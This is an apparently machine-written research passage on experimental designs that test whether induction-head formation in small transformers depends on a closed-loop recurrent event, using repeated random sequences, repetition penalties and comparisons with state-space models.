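A suitable task for a two-layer transformer is to predict each next token in a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. With a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens, guessing gives a loss of 6.9 on the second copy. Once induction heads form, that loss can fall almost to zero, while the first copy remains unpredictable. Recording the loss on each copy separately makes the drop easier to see than it would be in ordinary text.

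The claim fails at the first step because an ordinary transformer has no recurrent state that training repeatedly updates. A researcher could instead choose a closed-loop map, such as the averaged-embedding feedback that Jones studied, and might well find a new cycle in every seed when the induction heads form. Loss would fall on the second copy but not on the first, as expected. But the induction heads alone could explain both the cycle and the loss pattern, because they also make repetition loops more likely.

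Blocking the heads would remove both the new cycle and the drop, so it would not separate the explanations. Supplying the right attention from the start, as Gopalani and Hu did on another task, would probably make both happen earlier. A better intervention would target only the loop. For example, training could include a small penalty for repetition in the model's generated text. As a sham, a control run could apply an equally strong penalty to an unrelated feature of that text. The training data would still reward the model for copying the first sequence, so we would expect induction heads to form and the loss to drop without the cycle. That result would refute the claim that the closed-loop event was necessary.

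Training a small state-space model on the same sequences, with matching training settings, would provide a further comparison. Its teacher-forced map cannot bifurcate, so if its loss drops in the same way, the two models may share a cause that does not depend on recurrence. Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B offer a less controlled comparison at a larger scale, because the Allen Institute for AI changed the learning-rate schedule and the data mixture as well as the architecture. A jump in only one of them could therefore have several explanations.

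The answer could differ for a looped transformer that applies the same two layers repeatedly, because the loop runs during training. Researchers could track the loop's fixed points on the repeated sequences, block a crossing with the same kind of constraint, and see whether the drop on the second copy still occurs.
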